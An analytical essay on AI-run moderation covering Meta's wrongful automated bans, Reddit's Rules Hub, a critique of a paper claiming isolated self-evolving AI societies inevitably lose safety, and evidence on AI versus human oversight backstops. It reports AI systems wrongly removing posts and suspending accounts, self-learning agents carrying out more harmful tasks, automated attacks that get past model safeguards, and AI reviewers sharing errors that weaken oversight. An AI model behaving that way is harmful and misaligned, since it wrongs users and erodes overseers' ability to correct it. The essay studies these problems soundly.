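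The journalist, Rodney and the Hansons all got help through a personal contact or a newspaper instead of the normal procedure. Meta had people who could overrule its systems, but ordinary members could hardly reach them. In a community where nobody could overrule the AI administrator, even a reporter's call would achieve nothing, so wrongful bans would probably last longer than they did at Meta. These cases can't show how an AI administrator would change the rules, because people write Meta's rules.

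### Complaints from inside Meta

In May 2026, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including people on the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation. By November, employees were describing "skeleton teams" to the Guardian. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 report on the Guardian's article, says that some groups had shrunk by half or two-thirds, whereas Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, says that some were down to half or two-thirds of their staff.

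The main complaint is the same in both reports. Employees said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove legitimate posts, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta, as the journalist did, now have trouble reaching anybody who can help.

Employees see cases that outsiders don't, but they may notice failures more than successes, and those whose colleagues have just lost their jobs are hardly neutral. The published numbers are inconclusive. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Some of the increase could come from more people reporting their cases to the group.

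That autumn, Meta's platforms mistakenly restricted a Florida Senate candidate, the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, and No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. No Kings lost its Instagram account during nationwide protests. Meta apologised and said that a tool using Anthropic's Claude had triggered the suspension, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

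Meta told the Guardian that claims of political bias were baseless and that users can appeal, and it repeated its 13% and 10% figures. Those figures compare decisions about content, but an automated security system suspended No Kings. Meta could be right about its content decisions and still have a serious problem with its security system.

### How a better average can hide worse mistakes

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints can both be true. The example below uses invented numbers for a platform that makes 100,000 moderation decisions a week, 90,000 about posts in a widely spoken language and 10,000 about posts in a smaller one. The overall improvement is the same as the one Meta reports.

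| Language of the post | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken | 90,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 3,150 (3.5%) |
| Smaller | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,200 (12%) |
| Both | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 4,350 (4.35%) |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall. Speakers of the widely spoken language face 30% fewer mistakes than before, but speakers of the smaller language face 2.4 times as many.

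The overall error rate is a weighted average:

E = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of all decisions, and e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. The smaller a group's share, the less its error rate affects E. If the second group received 1% of the decisions and the AI's error rate for the first group was about 3.4%, the AI could get all of the second group's decisions wrong and still make 13% fewer mistakes overall.

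The same thing can happen with a topic. The radio forum's mistaken rule about live circuits caused 150 wrongful removals a day, only 1.5% of the administrator's 10,000 daily decisions. If the administrator was more accurate than human moderators on everything else, the forum could lose an entire subject while its average accuracy improved.

Repeated mistakes can also do more damage than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose human reviewers each wrongly remove 5% of the posts in some dialect, independently of one another. The chance that a member loses three posts in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. An AI system that misreads a word the member uses all the time may remove all three. Meta gives accounts strikes for many violations and disables accounts that reach a set number. Consistently misreading one word could therefore get a member banned, which scattered mistakes would rarely do.

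A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, either. If the AI's error rate is 13% lower than that of human moderators but it makes 15% more decisions, it makes about as many mistakes as they did.

It is unclear whether Meta's mistakes are concentrated in this way, because its description of the new systems gives no error rates by language. Meta says the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before, but they could still perform poorly in some of those languages.

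APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that cuts to safety teams do most harm in the Global South, where understaffing and poor handling of appeals were already problems. Where Meta had hardly any reviewers for a language, even a mediocre AI system might be an improvement. But Meta would also have few human decisions in that language to train or test the system on, so it might not notice if the system was bad.

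### Reddit lets each community choose

In August 2026, Reddit presented Rules Hub, a tool that leaves more of these choices to the people in each community. Reddit's older tool, Automod, mostly looks for words and patterns that volunteer moderators have specified. Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). The moderators still write the rules, and they choose whether the AI sends a suspect post to their queue, filters it or removes it outright.

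In Baum and Laux's terms, the moderator is a gate if the AI only sends a post to the moderation queue, because the post stays up until somebody removes it. If the AI removes the post itself, the moderator is a switch and can put it back. On Reddit, a filtered post stays hidden until a moderator approves it, so filtering works like removal when a subreddit's moderators are away.

Moderators can also test a rule on old posts before they turn it on, and later read logs of why the AI acted. Testing on old posts would probably have exposed the problem with the radio forum's ban on live circuits, because the founders would have seen it remove years of sound advice. It would help less with problems that develop later, such as a new joke that the AI misclassifies as a threat.

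A badly worded rule in Rules Hub affects one subreddit, where the moderators know the members and their jokes, while Meta applies one set of rules across billions of posts. But thousands of subreddits may come to rely on the same language models, so a weakness in one model could affect them all, whatever their rules.

There is little evidence yet about how well Rules Hub works. Reddit tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities and has made it available to new subreddits, with a wider release planned for later in 2026. The company says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Moderators who take part in a trial probably pay closer attention than most, so even good results might not apply to a neglected subreddit.

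Horne remarks that a subreddit's Automod rules may have been written years ago by someone who has since disappeared. The same could happen with Rules Hub. If a moderator turns on automatic removal and then stops logging in, the AI will keep interpreting and enforcing rules that nobody maintains. Such a subreddit would resemble the radio forum more than YouTube or Meta ever did, although its AI still could not rewrite the rules.

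## Is drift inevitable in a community closed to outside correction?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that an AI system is bound to become less safe if it keeps learning from itself and nobody outside it has any influence on it. A subreddit whose moderators have stopped logging in is not closed in this way, because it still has human members and Reddit's staff could step in.

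They call this the *self-evolution trilemma*. A society of AI agents, they argue, cannot have all three of these properties:

- continuous self-evolution: the agents keep training on material they produce themselves
- complete isolation: they receive no human labels, corrections or other outside guidance
- safety invariance: they remain as safe as they were at the start

Part of the argument is sound and applies to the radio forum, but the mathematics does not establish that decline is inevitable.

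### The trilemma in symbols

Wang and colleagues represent human standards of safety with π*, a distribution that gives each possible text the probability that an ideally safe system would write it. Nobody can write π* down in full. For the radio forum, it would describe the decisions of someone who applied the charter perfectly.

Θ(t) is the state of the society after round t. It contains every agent's parameters, the numbers that determine how the agent behaves. In each round, the agents generate a set of texts and then all retrain on it, which produces Θ(t+1).

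The society is isolated if π* has no influence on the next state beyond what the current state already contains:

P(Θ(t+1) | Θ(t), π*) = P(Θ(t+1) | Θ(t))

The agents may have learned a great deal about human standards before the isolation began, but they learn nothing new about them afterwards.

The measure of safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

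D(π* ‖ P) = Σ π*(z) · log[π*(z) / P(z)]

The sum runs over all texts z, and P(z) is the probability that the society produces z. D is zero if the society matches π* exactly, and it grows as texts that are common under π* become rare in the society. Suppose an administrator following the charter would keep 90% of a certain kind of borderline criticism, but the AI administrator keeps only half. With natural logarithms, D is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

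### Why lost information does not come back

The first step of the proof concerns mutual information, written I(π*; Θ). It measures how much the state of the system would help someone guess the standard. (This makes sense only if the standard is uncertain. One can imagine that the founders drew their charter at random from many possible charters, and that a stranger who sees only the administrator has to work out which one they drew.)

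The stranger could look at the old state and then the new one, or the other way round, and would learn the same amount in total:

I(π*; Θ(t)) + I(π*; Θ(t+1) | Θ(t)) = I(π*; Θ(t+1)) + I(π*; Θ(t) | Θ(t+1))

The second term on the left is what the new state adds for someone who already knows the old one. In an isolated system this is zero, because the new state comes only from the old one and chance. The last term on the right is what the old state would add for someone who knows the new one, and it cannot be negative. It follows that

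I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t))

This result is called the data processing inequality. Suppose the administrator's notes have lost the sentence that protects rude criticism, and no trace of it survives anywhere else in the system. However often the administrator rereads and reorganises its notes, it could restore the sentence only by luck.

### How rare behaviour disappears

The inequality shows that information about π* cannot grow, but not that it must shrink. To show that it must, Wang and colleagues use a sampling argument. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it is absent from N independent samples is (1 − p)^N. For example, a behaviour with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time.

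At the radio forum, such a behaviour would occur about ten times a day. But if the administrator learned each day from a random 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions, the sample would contain no example of the behaviour on more than a third of days.

The outcome depends on how the system learns. The simplest learner copies the frequencies in its latest sample, so a behaviour missing from one sample never returns. With 1,000 samples a round, a behaviour that starts at a frequency of 0.001 has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Larger samples make early loss much less likely. With 10,000 samples, the chance that the behaviour is missing from the first round is about 1 in 22,000.

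Language models can still produce something that was missing from their latest training data if it resembles something that was there. Wang and colleagues therefore add the assumption that if a behaviour and everything close to it are missing from the sample, the behaviour's probability tends to shrink by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term.

Their final theorem depends on this assumption. It concerns a safe behaviour that matters under π* but has become so rare in the society that samples often miss it and everything like it. The behaviour then tends to decay, and the divergence from π* can grow as probability either moves to unsafe behaviour or concentrates on a few safe behaviours.

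The theorem thus applies only after some safe behaviour has become very rare, and the corollary states only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation. The paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that safety is "always vanishing".

### Tests of agents that learn from themselves

Wang and colleagues also ran two small societies for 20 rounds, both built on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both improved through reinforcement learning (training by reward). In the other, agents discussed a topic each round and stored summaries in memory.

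The researchers tested both societies with 817 questions that measure truthfulness and with 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack designed to get past a model's safeguards. In the society trained by reward, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and truthfulness fell. In the society with memory, resistance to the attack declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

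The experiment had no comparison society that received outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. The first society was also already far from safe under attack when it started, with a score of 3.6.

The societies may not have been isolated. The first followed the design of *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which relies on an external search engine. The second followed *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose agent can search an outside knowledge base and earns rewards for matching known correct answers. Wang and colleagues do not describe cutting off these sources. If they left them in place, the result is weaker evidence for the trilemma but still worrying, because it would mean access to outside facts did not stop the agents from becoming less safe.

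Other researchers have found similar declines. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that retrained on programming tasks they had set themselves, and safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. It also tested a coding agent that only added to its memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents a memory of harmless tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had adapted themselves with agents that had not.

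| Study | Measure | Without self-learning | With self-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Harmful web tasks carried out | 17% | 23% |
| *SEABench* | Safety failures in 3,435 attempts | 833 (24%) | 1,105 (32%) |

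Zhao and colleagues' results are the most relevant to an AI administrator because the underlying models never changed and only the memory grew. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful tasks, almost the same share as with no memory.

They attribute the decline to what the memories contained. Records of completed tasks show an agent how to act but rarely when to hold back. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless tasks.

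None of these agents had to be isolated to become less safe. The coding agent learned from a standard set of real programming problems. Isolation may prevent recovery, but these studies suggest something else can start the decline.

### Where the proof falls short

The inequality allows the loss to be zero. If the administrator's state includes a copy of the charter that the administrator cannot edit, no information about the charter is ever lost, even in complete isolation. Wang and colleagues exclude this possibility by having agents retrain only on their latest output.

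Research on *model collapse*, the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models, shows how much the outcome depends on whether training keeps the original data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes a "total collapse", in which a model loses all information about the original data. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if the original human data stays in the training set and synthetic data is added to it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated retraining as a random walk and examines how much data each round needs to prevent collapse. These papers measure how well models fit data, not how safely they behave, but they show that a system can retrain on its own output without losing the information in its original data.

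A model that never retrains can also stay as it is. This is consistent with the trilemma, since such a model gives up self-evolution. In practice, a forum's founders could use a fixed model, give it the charter afresh for every decision and let it keep no memory. Its decisions could still become less suitable as the members' jokes and habits changed, but it would not be training itself to make worse ones.

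A bigger problem is that an administrator can have information about π* and still act unsafely. It could store the charter word for word and ignore it. Conduct can also improve while information stays the same or falls, as later work by some of the same team shows. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same inequality to skills and conclude that a model that learns only from itself cannot gain information about the ability it is trying to acquire. Yet when they tested self-training in mathematics, accuracy rose until round 4, levelled off and began to decline at round 9. The model evidently learned to make better use of the information it already had. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) makes a related distinction between the information in a system and what a learner with limited computing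 power can extract from it.

The divergence D is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose π* gives equal probability to ten polite wordings of a removal notice, and the administrator uses one of them 99.1% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. D is then about 3.9, ten times its value when the administrator removed far too much criticism. Repeating one polite wording harms nobody, yet it counts as the greater loss of safety under this measure.

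Sampling also does not favour harm, since rare unsafe behaviour can disappear from a sample as easily as rare safe behaviour. For the simple learner that copies frequencies, the average probability of each behaviour stays the same from one round to the next. A steady move towards harm needs something that favours unsafe behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests that selection could do this if an agent keeps the changes that score well and the scoring leaves out some safety constraints. The survey calls this only "a possible mechanism" and adds that usefulness and safety need not conflict.

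Other reviews from autumn 2026 leave the question open. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites many cases of declining safety but treats it as unresolved whether a loop with no human input could preserve a safety property. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of which safety properties could survive repeated updates, and under what assumptions.

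### Did Moltbook meet the conditions?

Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as a representative closed society and cite six kinds of failure there as support for their theory. But people could post on Moltbook and instruct their agents, so it was not isolated.

It is also doubtful that Moltbook's agents evolved much. Moltbook did not retrain any models, so the agents could adapt only through their memories and files. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether they did. The researchers divided each agent's posts into successive groups, for example of ten, and checked whether each group was closer in content to the best-rated posts of the previous group than to the worst-rated ones. On average, agents' posts did not move toward their best-rated earlier posts, and the results were much the same when the votes were shuffled at random. Nor did agents'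 posts become more like the posts they had commented on.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles and shifted their content towards patterns that earned upvotes. Different methods could explain why the findings disagree, and some agents could also shift slightly without changing the average.

The individual cases are weak evidence too. One of them, labeled a "sycophancy loop", began with a post urging AI systems to break free of human control. The post came from WinWard, one of the four spam accounts that Li attributes to a single human operator. In another case, labeled a "collusion attack", an agent posted what looked like a secret access key. Others joked about it, but they also warned against using the key and recommended replacing it immediately, which is sound security advice. None of the six cases includes a measurement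 of how safely the same agents behaved earlier, so they can't establish a decline.

Wang and colleagues explain the failures by analogy with the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that isolated systems become more disordered. They compare safety to order. But in one of these failures, an agent repeated the same bland reply, which they describe as "perfect order". The analogy predicts very little if both disorder and excessive order count as confirmation, though the proof does not rely on the analogy.

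### What carries over to an AI administrator

The trilemma does not show that an AI administrator must drift, or how fast it would. It gives no reason to think that g exceeds 1 in the earlier feedback model. An isolated administrator might settle at a low and stable rate of wrongful removals.

The inequality still applies no matter how the administrator learns. If the system has lost every trace of a protection in the charter, the administrator cannot recover it by reviewing its own decisions. Rare cases are probably the most vulnerable. A kind of post that comes up once in 100,000 decisions would not appear in about half of all weeks at the radio forum, so an administrator that learned only from the past week would often have no example of how to treat it. The charter might protect such cases, for instance a post that quotes abuse in order to report it.

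The bias that Zhao and colleagues found in agents' memories may also affect moderation. An administrator's log records the posts it removed and the members it suspended. If the administrator makes no entry when it leaves a post alone, its memory will contain many examples of intervention and few of restraint. This is an inference from results on web and household tasks, and nobody has tested it on moderation.

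The isolation condition does not apply so easily to the forum, because it has human members. They know something about the charter, so their posts, reports and departures contain information about π*. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 removals are wrongful, and half of the members affected by those 50 appeal, compared with 5% of those affected by the other 950. That makes about 73 appeals, of which 25 are justified. An appealed removal would then have about a 34% chance of being wrongful, compared with 5% for all removals, which is valuable information if the administrator uses it. But if its working rules classified appeals as abuse, the administrator would record them as about 73 more violations.

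Human feedback can also mislead an administrator. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with satisfied customers and starts offering refunds nobody requested. A forum administrator that learned from upvotes might similarly come to tolerate popular insults. It needs outside information about the charter, and members' approval is only a rough guide to that.

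## Does the backstop have to be human?

A closed system can't recover the parts of its charter that it has lost. This is the sound part of the trilemma, and it is a reason to have something outside the loop. The usual proposal is a *human backstop*, meaning people outside the automated loop who have the information, authority and technical means to overrule it. But a second AI system could also check the first, at any hour and for much less money, so requiring people needs a separate justification.

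There are four arguments for a human backstop. People bring in information from outside, they make different mistakes from the model, and they can be held accountable for what happens. Members may also have a claim to be judged by other people, whatever the error rates.

### Knowledge from outside the loop

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) revisits an experiment in which people who could question a language model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who questioned the model for more than one turn were less likely to get the answer right. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. If so, they did well partly because they knew some things that the model did not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

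A current model probably already knows more about electrical safety than most radio restorers. It is less likely to know why everyone on the forum now teases one member about his soldering. But an AI administrator reads every post, so it may pick up a new joke sooner than a founder who has been away for a year. Members' appeals and reports can also bring it outside information without any person ruling on them.

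Some questions about the charter need an answer from the founders themselves. Suppose a member asks whether it allows advice on repairing televisions, which the founders never discussed. A model might predict their answer very accurately, but only their actual answer settles the question, because it is their charter. They can give it without reviewing ordinary removals, so this argument supports only a small human role, but better models would not remove the need for it.

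### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer helps only with cases that the first got wrong and the second gets right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of cases that both miss:

both miss = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁)] · √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of violations that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of violations get past both. If their errors always coincide (ρ = 1), 10% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. On a forum where 1,000 posts a day break the charter, both reviewers would miss 10 violations a day in the first case and 100 in the second.

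Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. The errors of two models from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for two models from different families. The table applies those correlations to an AI administrator that misses 10% of violations. The error rates are invented, and so is the person whose errors are independent of the administrator's.

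| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Model from another family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| More accurate model from the same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Person who judges independently | 20% | 0 | 2.0% |

Switching to another model family helps less than finding a more accurate model. Gorbett and colleagues saw much the same in their data. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A person can be a valuable check even if they are much less accurate than the AI. In this example, someone whose errors were fully independent could miss 42% of violations and still be as useful as the second model in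 the top row.

Larger panels of AI reviewers run into the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size k and the average correlation φ between its members' errors:

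independent votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) · φ]

With the measured correlation between judges' errors (φ = 0.39), nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers.

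As models improve, AI reviewers may become more likely to share the errors of the models they check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that people defer more to AI reviewers as mistakes become harder to spot, while those reviewers become more likely to make the same mistakes.

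*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with a different kind of AI judge, though nobody is sure why. Its suggested causes include shared training, unwritten conventions, and judges that read instructions too literally. The last two would matter a good deal on a forum whose charter is a page of ordinary sentences.

Copies of one model are even more alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic concludes that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others in the same position probably will too. It expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents differ in their models and background. An appeals agent that runs on the administrator's model and reads the same working rules doesn't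 differ from the administrator in either respect.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This probably overstates how independent people are, because Kohli built the panels by drawing answers at random from those recorded for each question, which hides any tendency of like-minded people to make the same mistakes across many questions. None of these studies tested moderation. Still, the evidence that AI reviewers share mistakes comes from several tasks and dozens of models, and it is a good reason to have at least some reviewers who are not language models.

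### Someone to answer for the decision

Unlike an AI administrator, the founders can pay compensation and lose their reputation. But having a person sign off on every ban isn't enough to make that person responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for responsibility: the system has to respond to human reasons, and its behaviour has to trace back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A volunteer who approves bans without knowing how the AI administrator chose them doesn't meet either condition.

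Ben Green makes the most developed criticism of such arrangements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do well. The requirement makes matters worse, because it gives a false sense of security about a faulty algorithm and lets those who sold or adopted it shift the blame to the overseer. Green would replace it with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human checks work, and the public would then review the agency's case.

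Green is writing about governments, which can take away someone's benefits or liberty. A radio forum doesn't need a public inquiry before it automates spam removal, but his demand for evidence is easy to apply there too. The founders could test whether their reviewers catch known mistakes before telling members that a human checks every ban.

The founders can also be responsible without reviewing individual posts, much as a restaurant owner answers for the food without tasting every dish. On this argument, the community needs named people who understand the system and can change or stop it, but not a human reviewer for every case.

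### A claim to be judged by people

It is hard to tell how many signers of the petition for human review at Meta specifically wanted a human, and how many just wanted a correct decision. Athenia Rodney, whose hacked accounts Meta banned, would probably have had little to complain about if an AI system had noticed the strange logins and restored everything within the hour.

Some people would object to a machine judging members even if it were accurate. A member facing expulsion after ten years may want to explain herself to someone who can understand what the place means to her and who could decide to make an exception. Being heard has value even when it doesn't change the verdict. This argument seems strong for expulsions and very weak for a deleted advertisement. It is also weaker where members knew from the start that an AI system would judge them and could easily leave for another community.

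Human judges can be hurtful too. Gilbert, who helps moderate Reddit's history forum AskHistorians, reports that its moderators sometimes ban real people they mistake for bots, and that some of those people withdraw from the community. Members also accuse each other of being bots. The accused are often people who are still learning English or have a disability, and one was a famous historian. AskHistorians has an appeals system, and the right to a human judge may amount to little more than the right to appeal to a person who will listen and can change the result.

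### Why people make poor overseers

Speed is the most obvious problem with a human backstop. If each of the three founders reviewed decisions for half an hour a day, at 20 seconds each, they would see 270 of the administrator's 10,000 decisions. Professional reviewers face the same pressure. According to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), overseers of systems such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases and a tight schedule. Holding every post for review could also cause harm, because an urgent warning about a dangerous repair would be delayed along with the spam.

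Accuracy may be a bigger problem than speed. Suppose the administrator gets 99% of its decisions right, and a founder, working independently, gets 95% right. Over 10,000 decisions, the founder would catch 95 of the administrator's 100 mistakes but would also disagree with 495 correct decisions. If the founder overruled the administrator every time they disagreed, the forum would have 500 mistakes instead of 100. Meta says its AI tools are already more accurate than its staff, and where that is true, a human veto used freely does harm.

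Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when people were not.

The result changes if the founder sees only cases where the administrator is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, 1,000 removals led to about 73 appeals, of which 25 were justified. A founder who was right 95% of the time would make about four mistakes on those appeals, whereas letting every removal stand would leave 25 mistakes in place. A founder who is less accurate than the administrator overall can therefore still be the better judge of appeals.

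But this assumes that the founder's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and people tend to approve what a machine proposes, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, told them that the model was usually but not always right, and let them check its claims online. After checking, participants became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but brought no overall gain.

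Experts can also defer to AI systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits, so deference doesn't always last, though the return was not necessarily an improvement. In the earlier forum example, if seeing the administrator's verdict first led a founder to accept 80% of its mistakes, both would miss 8% of violations, which is worse than any row in the table, including the one for a second model from the same family.

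People also lose the skill to intervene when they rarely use it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an *irony of automation*: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to AI agents. They describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A founder who has not heard an appeal for two years would be similarly unprepared if a hundred members suddenly claimed that their bans were unfair, because the working rules would have changed many times and he would not recognize most of the names.

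Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their skills, and building pauses into the software so that overseers think before they approve. Their position paper doesn't test whether these measures work together. As a quick version of these measures, each of the forum's founders could decide twenty cases a week before seeing what the administrator did, which would take about seven minutes at 20 seconds a case. This would keep the founders in practice and prevent them from simply copying the administrator's verdicts.

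Moderation itself harms some of the people who do it. Gilbert describes volunteer moderation as stressful and unsupported, and reviewing violence or child abuse for a large platform can traumatise people. If an AI system can take over most of this work, insisting that humans review every case harms reviewers in a way that error rates don't measure, and the people who insist on it are seldom the reviewers themselves.

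### When the owner is the problem

The case for a human backstop depends on the humans meaning well. Suppose one founder wants to ban the members who criticise him. An AI administrator that follows the charter would not ban them, and would be their best protection. But if the human backstop had unlimited authority, the founder could use it to overrule the AI.

Removing the override would solve this problem, but then nobody could correct the administrator. It would be better to separate the power to stop the AI system from the power to direct it against somebody. Any founder could pause the administrator or restore a post alone, because such a mistake is usually easy to undo, except when a post reveals private information. Expelling a member over the administrator's objection, or weakening a protection in the charter, would need the agreement of people the founder did not choose. In the CoordX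 town, a shared record that others had to accept stopped a dishonest host, and a similar arrangement might restrain a dishonest founder.

### Alternatives to a founder with an override

| Backstop | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer from another developer | Can check every decision | Shares many of the administrator's mistakes |
| Hard constraint | Holds whatever the AI system decides | Cannot judge what a post means |
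| Member jury | Fresh judgement, and no lasting power to abuse | Slow, and has little experience of past cases |
| Elected moderators | Regular practice, and voters can remove them | May neglect an unpopular minority |
| Founders | Authority over the charter | Little time, and often nobody to overrule them |

AI reviewers are more useful than the evidence on their shared errors might suggest. *SynthAVE* (2026) calculated that its 21 AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge, though Kohli's panel of nine did no better than its best member. Disagreement between AI reviewers is also a useful warning. Kohli's panel was wrong 9% of the time when its judges were unanimous and 37% of the time when they disagreed.

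If people had reviewed only the questions on which the judges disagreed, they would have seen about 250 of that panel's 280 mistakes. But they would have had to review two-thirds of all the questions, and nobody would have checked the 29 mistakes on which the judges all agreed. A forum would probably have fewer disputes to review, because everyday moderation has more obvious cases, such as plain spam. It would still have unanimous mistakes, which is a reason for people to check some undisputed cases too.

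A jury of members avoids giving any one person lasting power, and the PolicyKit software can already run one with randomly selected members. But if twelve jurors each spent ten minutes on each of twenty daily appeals, they would spend a total of 40 hours a day, so the forum would have to reserve juries for expulsions and important rule changes.

Discussion can also make a jury worse. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running on the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same weakness, since people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Jurors could guard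 against this by writing down their own view, and anything unusual they know, before they talk.

Elected moderators come closer to solving Bainbridge's problem because they hear cases every week. Members can also vote them out. But members who like a bully may well elect moderators who tolerate him, so elected moderators need the charter as much as an AI administrator does.

Juries and elections have a weakness specific to AI-run communities, which is that the administrator's past decisions to admit and expel members determine who can serve or vote. The administrator also ranks posts, which affects how many members see each candidate's statement. If it has spent six months expelling critics, a random jury will contain few of them and may sincerely find nothing wrong. Keeping expelled members eligible for a year would help, provided the founders hold the list and the administrator cannot edit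 it.

People have to keep the authority to decide what the community is for, because hard constraints and AI reviewers apply standards that somebody else chose. If a standard turns out to be bad, a person has to change it. The founders could keep that authority or give it to a jury or an elected group.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest to requiring a human backstop for online communities. Under Article 20(6), in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave those decisions to automation alone. The rule covers only complaints, so an AI system may still remove a post or suspend its author without human approval.

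Article 20(6) sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't define supervision. A company could employ one qualified person to approve hundreds of AI recommendations an hour and argue that it had complied. A regulator or court might disagree, but the wording alone does little to exclude the kind of oversight that Green criticises.

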